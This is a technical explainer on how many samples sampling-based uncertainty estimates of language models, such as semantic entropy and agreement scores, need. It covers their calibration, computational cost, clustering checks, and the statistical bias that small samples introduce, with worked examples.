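# How many samples sampling-based uncertainty estimates of language models need, and what they cost

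## How repeated answers become an uncertainty score

A large language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Sampling-based uncertainty estimation asks the model one question several times and measures how much the answers disagree, on the assumption that well-learned answers recur and made-up ones vary. The method needs no reference answer, and its simplest form uses only the model's text output. Each extra answer takes computation, so users have to decide how few are enough.

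A sample is one complete, randomly generated answer from the model to a given question. The sample budget, N, is the number of samples per question used to compute the score. The model usually also gives a separate main answer, which the user sees, and the score is meant to predict whether that answer is right.

How much the samples vary depends partly on a setting, the temperature. At each step the model assigns a raw score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software converts these scores into probabilities:

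$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is the temperature. Take a point in a sentence where only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Close to zero, the likelier token comes out practically every time. Researchers therefore tend to draw the main answer at a low temperature, where it is near the model's best guess, and the samples at a higher one, because ten copies of the best guess would reveal nothing about the alternatives.

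### From ten answers to one number

A model can give the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, comes to 0.94 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) over the three strings. Merging the two strings that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33 nats, which is the semantic entropy. Estimating semantic entropy involves drawing N answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups.

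Answers are grouped by entailment, so two answers belong to the same meaning cluster if each implies the other, given the question. The question is included because the word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. A language model checks for entailment, either a small one trained for the purpose or a general one with a suitable prompt. The procedure compares each sample in turn with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none match. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to test their small entailment model. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the answers come from a supporting passage.

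For the last step, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two formulas. One weights each sample by its probability under the model. Write $\tilde p(s)$ for the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answer $s$; taking the mean keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The probability of a cluster $C_i$ is the sum over its samples, rescaled so that all the clusters together add up to one:

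$$\hat P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde p(s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde p(s_j)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i \hat P(C_i)\,\ln \hat P(C_i)$$

The other formula, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses only $n_i$, the number of samples in each cluster:

$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{N}$$

This version works even when a commercial provider returns only text. Statisticians call it a plug-in estimator because it uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that its estimates are too low on average when N is small.

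Suppose ten samples name the birthplace of a composer: six say Vienna, two Salzburg, one Graz and one Linz. The cluster counts are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.46 = 1.09 \text{ nats.}$$

The weighted formula would generally give a different result. For example, if each Vienna answer had a length-normalised probability of 0.9 and each of the other four had 0.5, Vienna's share would rise from 0.60 to 0.73 and the entropy would drop to 0.86.

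### Agreement and stated confidence

The agreement score is a cruder summary of the same ten answers. It is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.6. Many researchers call it self-consistency, after the technique of sampling several answers and returning the most common one. It was first used on tasks where answers are easy to match, such as multiple choice and arithmetic. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, extend it to free text by defining it over meaning clusters.

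| Cluster counts, N = 10 | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

The agreement score depends only on the size of the largest cluster, so it is the same whether the remaining four samples share one meaning or split into three. The entropy rises from 0.67 in the first case to 1.09 in the second.

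Another method is to prompt the model to state how confident it is in its answer. This number is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. One sample is enough to get it, while several samples give several numbers to combine. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) averages the stated confidence over only the samples that gave the majority answer.

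### Ranking and calibration

All these scores are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. For example, three wrong answers with entropies of 1.09, 0.69 and 0 and two right answers with entropies of 0.33 and 0 form six wrong–right pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in four pairs, the two answers tie at zero in one, and the right answer has the higher entropy in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

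Farquhar and colleagues add a measure closer to practice, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC). A system that refuses to answer the questions it is most uncertain about should be more accurate on the rest. Rejection accuracy at X% is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the least uncertainty, and the AURAC summarises this over all values of X. Unlike the AUROC, the AURAC depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy.

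Both measures use only the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of answers with a confidence of 70% are right. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size.

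A score can have a high AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse. If a model states 95% confidence for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its 90% answers are never right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the opposite example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. They also note that raising every confidence by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

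Sampling-based scores are not necessarily calibrated. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so converting a value such as 1.09 nats into a chance of error requires questions with known answers. The agreement score lies between 0 and 1, but it moves in steps of 1/N and measures repetition rather than correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested it with a large N of 50 at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The calibration error was 0.41. Ding saw the same overconfidence in an exploratory check on newer Claude models. In a smaller comparison on 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, averaging the ranks of several confidence signals ordered the answers about as well as the agreement score alone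 (rank correlations with correctness of 0.30 and 0.31) but reduced the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13.

Calibration also varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors from 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Enough samples to separate safer answers from riskier ones may therefore still give misleading percentages.

### Where the number ten comes from

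Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed an average of 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

A year later, Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test on six open models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They tested each model on five datasets of 400 questions, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP), for a total of 30 model–task pairs. The models answered in one sentence. They were not given supporting passages, because with the passages they made too few mistakes to study. For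 each question, the researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 and a main answer at 0.1. GPT-3.5 clustered the samples, and GPT-4 compared the main answer with the reference.

Averaged over the 30 pairs, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691. P(True), in which the model is shown the sampled answers and estimates the probability that the main one is true, reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the weighted one. The paper reports these averages without standard errors, on the grounds that the spread depends more on the choice of models and datasets than on the method. The consistency of semantic entropy's result, which stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, is more persuasive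 than the average. Still, an AUROC of 0.79 means that when a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the wrong answer gets the lower uncertainty score roughly one time in five.

Farquhar and colleagues chose ten samples after an analysis in the paper's supplement, but did not use ten throughout. To check 150 factual claims in biographies written by GPT-4, they drew only three new answers to each question and added the original claim. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the accompanying blog post by OATML (the Oxford group behind both papers), says that more samples are better "but 5 or so is plenty".

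Later researchers mostly kept using ten samples. McCabe and colleagues cite four papers that do so, including the two from Oxford, and call ten the "typical" sample size. So the convention comes from tests of 2022 and 2023 models on short factual questions. Ten is a reasonable starting point, but current models may need more or fewer.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if another random seed would have produced a different one. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

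Samples can also disagree when the model's answer is correct. Asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, LLaMA 2 gave 1 October 1998 in some samples and just 1998 in others. The clustering step separated the two, so a correct answer was scored as uncertain. Questions with several acceptable answers have a similar effect, since samples can differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. How well an uncertainty score predicts errors therefore depends on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 estimators, sampling-based and other, on four tasks with three models of the LLaMA 2 and Mistral generation. They found that the link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

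The more serious gap is that the method will not catch mistakes the model makes consistently, as Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper (2024). A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it, and Wang and colleagues point out that its samples can all agree and all be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with N = 5.

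Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these cases by calling an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's temperature-zero answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy separated self-consistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, against 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Much of that gap follows from the definition, since errors selected for agreement will score low on a measure of disagreement. The finding about how often these errors occur is more informative. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Drawing more samples does not help detect them, because if the model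 gives the same wrong answer every time, the samples form a single cluster and the entropy is zero whether there are ten or a hundred.

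## What each extra sample costs

For each extra sample, the model has to write another complete answer, and a program has to compare that answer with the earlier ones. If the prompt has P tokens and a typical answer has L, scoring one question with N samples costs roughly

$$C(N) = aP + N\,bL + c\,M(N)$$

where $a$ is the cost of reading one token, $b$ the cost of writing one, $M(N)$ the number of checks for equivalent meaning and $c$ the cost of each check. Going from N to N + 1 samples adds one answer, $bL$, and a few checks.

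The first term doesn't grow with N because the model can process the prompt once, store the intermediate results for every token (the key–value cache), and generate all N samples from them. Without this sharing, the term becomes $NaP$. Ten samples for a question about a 5,000-token document would then require processing 50,000 tokens, which could easily take more compute than generating ten short answers.

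The second term is usually larger. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) counts the tokens that different methods generate. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, semantic entropy took 195.9 tokens per question on CoQA, compared with 19.4 for a single answer. On emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, it took 430.2, compared with 43.3.

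The cost of a tenfold increase depends on the length of each output. At N = 10, a 30-token answer requires 300 output tokens, while a reasoning model that writes a 10,000-token chain of thought requires 100,000. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the samples cost 0.3 cents per question for the short answer and $1 for the reasoning model. A company with a thousand questions a day would hardly notice paying $3 a day for short answers, but it would have to budget for the $1,000 a day that the reasoning model costs.

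Farquhar and colleagues estimate the total at roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. This includes the comparisons as well as the samples, of which they suggest about five. They consider this much computation acceptable because it is often comparable to having the model reason step by step before it answers. That argument doesn't apply to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in every sample, so sampling multiplies the reasoning too.

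### Price and waiting time

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) calculates costs for eight open models on Amazon's Bedrock service from the token counts Bedrock reported and its November 2026 list prices. The questions were arithmetic, multiple choice and trivia, with short answers.

| Samples | Price per 1,000 questions | Median wait, all calls in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.070 | 0.69 s |
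| 5 | $0.354 | about 1.45 s (estimated) |
| 10 | $0.708 | about 1.78 s (estimated) |

The price rises in proportion to N, so these calls got no discount for repeating the prompt. The choice of model affects the price about as much as the number of samples does. Calling each of two models once cost $0.040 per 1,000 questions for the cheapest pair and $0.331 for the most expensive, about eight times as much.

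When calls run in parallel, the wait grows much more slowly than the price. Ten calls made one after another would take about seven seconds, but ten parallel calls take only as long as the slowest. If call times are independent and a share $F(t)$ of single calls finish within time $t$, all N finish within $t$ with probability $F(t)^N$. The median wait for ten samples is the time within which 93% of single calls finish, since $0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$. For five samples, it is the time within which 87% finish. Chejarla timed only single calls at temperature zero, and estimated the waits for five and ten samples by drawing that many of the measured times and taking the longest. Chains of thought can vary widely in length, so a reasoning model's slowest sample may delay the score for much longer.

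People who run a model on their own hardware can generate all the samples in one batch. The chip has to load the model's weights from memory at each step, but one load can serve every answer in the batch. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) timed Qwen3-4B on a slice of an Nvidia H100 chip, using 200 questions from each dataset. On CoQA, the median time rose 7%, from 4.14 seconds for one answer to 4.41 seconds for a batch of ten. On SQuAD, it rose 71%, from 0.75 to 1.28 seconds. The absolute times are specific to this hardware. Even when the batch adds little waiting time, it uses capacity that a busy server could have used for other users' questions.

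Reported speedups for alternatives to sampling need a similar correction. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes an estimate that takes one backward pass through the model, the computation normally used in training. It ran 46 to 107 times faster than sampling-based methods on an H100, but these timings exclude generating the main answer, which the user needs with either method. Suppose the main answer takes 1 second, ten samples run in sequence take 10 seconds, and the alternative takes 0.1 seconds. The alternative is 100 times faster than sampling, but the total time falls only tenfold, from 11 seconds to 1.1.

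### Counting the comparisons

N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a test of mutual entailment checks each pair in both directions. Comparing every pair therefore takes N(N − 1) checks, which is 20 for five samples, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred.

The clustering procedure usually needs far fewer checks, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. If ten answers all agree, each of the last nine needs one comparison, or two checks, for a total of 18. In the earlier example of a composer's birthplace, six answers were Vienna, two Salzburg, one Graz and one Linz. If the clusters first appear in that order, the procedure makes 13 comparisons (26 checks). In the reverse order it makes 29 (58 checks), because it compares every Vienna answer after the first with three other clusters before the Vienna cluster. With four clusters, even a hundred samples need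 at most 780 checks. The count reaches the full N(N − 1) only when every answer has a different meaning, so the most uncertain questions also need the most checks.

The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models' judgments don't always follow this rule, and when they don't, the clusters can depend on the order of the samples.

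Kuhn and colleagues had another reason to think that clustering adds little computing time. Their entailment model had 1.5 billion parameters, and one comparison took less time than generating one token with the much larger model that wrote the answers. Newer measurements also show that clustering adds little time, even when the answering model is small. Kim and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds for clustering ten answers on CoQA and 0.13 seconds on SQuAD, which was 4% and 9% of the total time for sampling and clustering. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports running times for semantic entropy and for predictive entropy, which needs samples but no clusters. On a set of real Google queries, semantic entropy took 3% to 8% longer than predictive entropy across six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

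The comparisons can still take a long time in a large evaluation. Chejarla had 297,463 pairs of answers to compare, and the entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used was too slow on the available hardware. A smaller model was fast enough, but a hand check of 200 pairs it had merged found 16 clear errors, such as treating "kiwano" and "kiwi" as the same answer.

When answers are short, using a large language model to judge whether they are equivalent can cost more than sampling them. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge in their main experiments because it agreed well with human raters. Each check sends the judge the question, two answers and an instruction, and gets one word back. Suppose that comes to 120 input tokens for 30-token answers. Ten samples then require between 2,160 input tokens, if they all agree, and 10,800, if they all differ. If the judge charges the same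 prices as the answering model and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the judging costs as much as 432 to 2,160 output tokens, compared with 300 for the samples themselves. For short answers, the judge should therefore be much cheaper than the answering model. With 10,000-token chains of thought, judging adds little to the total cost, because the samples take 100,000 tokens and the judge needs to compare only the final answers.

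Some tasks need no judge, because a program can match numbers and multiple-choice letters exactly with almost no computation. For free text, another option is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings lie close together. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that this takes one model pass per answer, and that comparing the pairs is then simple arithmetic. A hundred samples would need 100 passes instead of up to 9,900. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tested the idea on four models with 7 billion parameters and report only a limited loss of AUROC. However, they tuned two clustering thresholds for each combination of model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires questions with known answers, and ordinary semantic entropy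 doesn't. At N = 10, switching to embeddings seems to gain little, since a small entailment model adds less than a tenth to the running time. Embeddings make more sense for a hundred samples, or as a replacement for an expensive judge.

### Long texts

A biography or a medical summary makes many claims, and two versions can agree on some and differ on others. They can also differ simply because one covers a person's family and the other the career. A single entropy for the whole text would mix all this together, so Farquhar and colleagues checked their GPT-4 biographies claim by claim:

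1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, in two calls of three questions each.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

The number of samples is the number of claims times the number of questions per claim times the number of answers per question. The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, so with 6 questions per claim and 3 answers per question, the procedure drew 2,700 answers. Splitting the texts took another 21 calls and writing the questions took 300, for a total of 3,021 calls, or about 144 per biography. The biographies averaged only 442 characters, roughly 70 words.

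With ten answers per question instead of three, the total would have been 9,321 calls, or about 444 per biography. A number of samples that is modest for one question can therefore be prohibitive for a page of text. The main expense here is input tokens, because each prompt repeats the biography up to that point, while each answer is only a few words long. Sharing the stored prompt between the three answers to a question would save more than shortening the answers.

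Asking fewer questions per claim would reduce the computation proportionally, but Farquhar and colleagues found that poorly targeted questions were the procedure's main source of errors. They ran the question-writing prompt twice because one run sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. The comparisons add less computation. Four items form at most six pairs, each checked in both directions, so 900 questions need at most 10,800 checks. A small entailment model also worked better than the large ones for this task.

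### Reusing computation between samples

Samples for the same question often begin with the same words. For example, several answers to a question about Brazil's capital may begin with "The capital of Brazil is" before they diverge, and ordinary sampling recomputes that opening for each one. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this repetition by storing the token scores of every finished answer.

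A model's scores for the next token depend only on the tokens before it. While a new answer matches the beginning of a stored one, the program can look up the scores and draw the next token from them without running the model. Once the new answer differs from every stored one, the program runs the model for the remaining tokens. Each token is still a fresh random draw from the correct probabilities, so this part of the method, which the paper calls selective inference, does not change the distribution of answers.

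Two further steps save computation but change the samples. In hard decoding, the program reuses a stored token instead of drawing a new one if that token was the most likely choice and had a probability above 0.8. In annealed decoding, the program lowers the temperature for words that seem to add little to the answer, which it judges by how similar the model's internal representations of the word and the prompt are. Both steps make the samples more alike, which is a drawback in a method that measures how much they differ.

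Gao and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, both with 7 billion parameters, using 400 questions from each of four datasets and a temperature of 0.8. They combined all three steps on three of the datasets but left out annealed decoding on SQuAD, where it gave significantly worse results. The method skipped the model computation for 50% to 67% of the tokens and ran 1.9 to 2.8 times faster on one H100. On TriviaQA with LLaMA 2, the time fell from 1,778 to 627 seconds. The average AUROC of seven detection scores never dropped by more than 0.5 points, and for semantic entropy the change ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.6. Some individual changes were larger than the averages, and one of the other scores lost five points on SQuAD.

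Most of the saving came from selective inference, the lossless part of the method. On TriviaQA, selective inference alone skipped 57% of the tokens and left the average AUROC practically unchanged (70.2, compared with 70.1 for ordinary sampling). Adding hard decoding raised the share of skipped tokens to 63% but lowered the AUROC to 67.7. With annealed decoding, the share was 67% and the AUROC was 69.7. Using selective inference alone therefore reduces computation without changing the score, but gives up about ten percentage points of reuse. The cache needs little extra memory, since the full pipeline increased peak memory by only 722 MB, or 2.6%.

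The speed-up is relative to generating the answers to a question one after another, which the method requires because each answer draws on the finished ones. Generating ten samples in parallel takes more computation but may well finish sooner, so reuse is better suited to processing many questions with less computation than to getting one score quickly. Reuse also requires control over the software that runs the model, which customers of a commercial service usually lack. Long chains of thought would probably benefit much less, because two 10,000-token answers that diverge after 200 tokens share only 2% of their length.

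## What a small sample does to the score itself

Drawing fewer samples saves money, but it also distorts the score. The distortion is easiest to calculate for a model with known probabilities. Suppose that a model asked for a composer's birthplace answers Vienna with probability 0.7, Salzburg with probability 0.2 and Graz with probability 0.1. Its true semantic entropy is

$$0.7\ln\frac{1}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{0.1} = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats.}$$

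A user who sees only N samples has to estimate this number from the cluster counts. The table shows how the estimates behave if the clustering makes no mistakes. The figures are exact and cover every possible set of samples.

| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discrete semantic entropy (nats) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of that score | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 | – |
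| Chance of missing Salzburg (0.2) | 64% | 33% | 11% | – |
| Chance of missing Graz (0.1) | 81% | 59% | 35% | – |
| Standard error of Vienna's share | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | – |
| Average agreement score | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

### Why the score comes out too low

Two samples agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which gives one cluster and a score of zero. They differ with probability 0.46, which gives two clusters of one sample each and a score of ln 2, or 0.69. Both scores are below the true entropy of 0.80, and the average score, 0.46 × 0.69 = 0.32, is well under half of it.

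The observed shares are right on average, so over many pairs Vienna makes up 70% of the answers. But entropy is a concave function of the shares, so the average entropy of the pairs is lower than the entropy of the average shares. A single pair contains at most two of the three cities, and usually just one.

An approximation for the size of the bias comes from expanding the function $-x \ln x$ around a meaning's true probability $p$. The observed share $x$ is equal to $p$ on average, so the first-order term vanishes. The second-order term is $-(x-p)^2/2p$, and the average of $(x-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)/N$. Each meaning therefore lowers the expected score by about $(1-p)/2N$. Summing over K possible meanings gives

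$$\text{expected DSE} \approx \text{true entropy} - \frac{K-1}{2N}.$$

For the composer, the formula predicts shortfalls of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 nats at N = 2, 5 and 10. The exact values are 0.48, 0.23 and 0.12.

The close match at N = 2 is a coincidence, because the next term in the expansion would add 0.32 and bring the predicted shortfall to 0.82, more than the entire entropy. The approximation works when the sample contains several answers for each meaning, and it can fail badly otherwise. With fifty equally likely meanings and ten samples, it predicts a shortfall of 2.45 nats, while the true shortfall is 1.73. It can also fail when some meanings are rare. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and ten others 0.1% of the time each, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.50 at N = 10. The shortfall can't exceed 0.08, because that is the true entropy and a score can't fall below zero.

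*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a more general version of this limit. The plug-in estimator's worst-case error doesn't shrink towards zero unless the number of samples is at least comparable to the number of categories.

Statisticians have known about the bias since the 1950s, and a popular remedy is to subtract an estimate of it. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) notes that some of these corrections need the number of alternatives to be known in advance or very small. For an open question to a language model, K is unknown, and the number of clusters in the sample is only a lower bound. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, add that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution. A later section covers the size of the bias in real models and the corrections for it.

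### Answers that never come up

A meaning with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ samples with probability $(1-p)^N$. For Salzburg, with $p = 0.2$, this is 64% at $N = 2$ and 11% at $N = 10$. To have a 95% chance of seeing a meaning at least once, a user needs 14 samples if its probability is 0.2, 29 if it is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01.

The chance of missing at least one answer is higher than the chance of missing any particular one. A set of ten samples misses at least one of the three cities 43% of the time. The score averages 0.47 in those cases and 0.85 in the other 57%, which is slightly above the true entropy. So at N = 10 the downward bias comes entirely from the sets that miss a city. A user who sees two clusters can't tell whether the model has only two answers or has a third that wasn't sampled.

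A small sample is more likely to miss a meaning when there are more possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a Zipf distribution, in which the second most likely meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With more than four meanings, they expect ten samples to miss at least one.

How much a missed meaning matters depends on its probability. McCabe and Huang use the term missing mass for the total probability of everything absent from the sample. Its expected value is

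$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N,$$

which for the composer comes to 0.27 at N = 2, 0.13 at N = 5 and 0.06 at N = 10. The observed shares always add up to one, although the true probabilities of the observed meanings add up to less whenever something is missing. The answers that did come up therefore tend to look more common than they are.

### Scatter between samples

The score also varies by chance. A meaning's observed share has a standard error of

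$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For Vienna at N = 10, the standard error is 0.14, so a share from 0.56 to 0.84 is within one standard error of the true value. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and the error is still 0.05 with a hundred samples.

The standard deviation of the entropy shrinks slowly at first, from 0.35 at N = 2 to 0.32 at N = 5, and then to 0.24 at N = 10. The bias falls faster, from 0.48 at N = 2 to 0.12 at N = 10, so with ten samples, chance causes more error than bias for a question like this one. Questions with many possible answers are different, because the bias grows with the number of meanings, while *Minimax rates of entropy estimation* gives an upper limit on the variance, of order $(\ln N)^2/N$, that holds for any number of categories.

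The bias can harm the ranking of questions because it lowers some scores more than others. At N = 10, a question that the model always answers the same way loses nothing, the composer question loses 0.12 nats, and the question with fifty equally likely answers loses 1.73. Their average scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.18 are still in the right order, but the gap between the last two has shrunk from 3.11 to 1.50, so chance can reverse their order more easily. The next section covers the effect on the AUROC.

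The agreement score is biased in the opposite direction. At N = 2 it is 1 when the samples agree and 0.5 when they differ, so its average is 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with a true value of 0.70. Vienna's share of the samples is unbiased, but the agreement score uses the share of whichever answer is most common in the sample. When Salzburg appears more often than Vienna by chance, the score uses Salzburg's share instead of Vienna's smaller one.

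By N = 10 this bias has almost disappeared for the composer, because Vienna is much more likely than any other city. The bias lasts longer when the top answers are almost equally likely. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the expected agreement score at N = 10 is still 0.62. A small sample thus makes the model look too certain by either measure, since the entropy comes out too low and the agreement too high.

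### Ties

Discrete semantic entropy depends only on cluster sizes, so it can take at most as many values as there are combinations of cluster sizes that add up to N. There are 2 combinations for two answers, 7 for five and 42 for ten. The table lists the seven for N = 5 and how often each occurs for the composer.

| Cluster sizes, N = 5 | Score (nats) | Probability for the composer |
|---|---|---|
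| 5 | 0 | 17% |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 37% |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0 |

With five samples, no split gives a score between 0.67 and 0.95, so the score can never equal the true value of 0.80. With ten samples, a split of 7, 2 and 1 gives exactly that value. The 42 possible splits of ten samples produce only 39 different scores, because three pairs of splits have the same score. For example, clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have the same entropy as clusters of 4, 3 and 3 (1.09 nats), although their agreement scores are 0.6 and 0.4.

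A question that the model always answers the same way scores zero at any N. The composer question also scores zero 54% of the time at N = 2, 17% at N = 5 and 3% at N = 10. When it does, the two questions tie and the score can't rank them.

Small samples also limit the choice of a threshold. With two samples, the only useful rule is to flag a question when the answers differ. If that flags 40% of questions and a company has enough reviewers for 15%, the company can't make the rule stricter without drawing more samples. Thresholds also don't carry over between sample sizes. The highest possible score with N samples is ln N, so a threshold of 1.7 nats chosen at N = 10 would never flag anything at N = 5, where the maximum is 1.61.

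Many questions can tie at a score of zero even with ten samples. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues on CoQA, ten answers formed an average of 1.27 clusters when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. Every question has at least one cluster, so at least 73% of the correctly answered questions and at least 23% of the incorrectly answered ones had exactly one. Discrete semantic entropy would give all of them a score of zero. Weighting the samples by their token probabilities breaks most other ties, but not these, because a single cluster's share of the total probability is always one.

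### The 2023 formula and its replacement

Kuhn and colleagues didn't use either of the formulas that are now standard. In 2023 they estimated semantic entropy as

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln P(C_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of clusters in the sample and $P(C_i)$ is the estimated probability of cluster $i$. They described this as an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one that replaces an exact average with an average over random draws.

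Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over randomly drawn answers, so a cluster with seven of the ten samples should count seven times. The 2023 formula counts every cluster once. With the exact probabilities from the composer example, it gives (0.36 + 1.61 + 2.30)/3 = 1.42 nats instead of 0.80, and more samples don't correct the error. The formula is also too sensitive to rare answers. If the model names a fourth city with probability 0.001, taken from Vienna's share, the true entropy rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, but the formula's result jumps to 2.79 once that city appears in a sample.

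Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* that the formula would be correct only if the clusters in the sum had been drawn according to their probabilities. They instead weight each logarithm by the cluster's probability, as in the standard entropy formula. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) made the same change and also rescaled the cluster probabilities, because length normalisation could otherwise push a cluster's sum above one.

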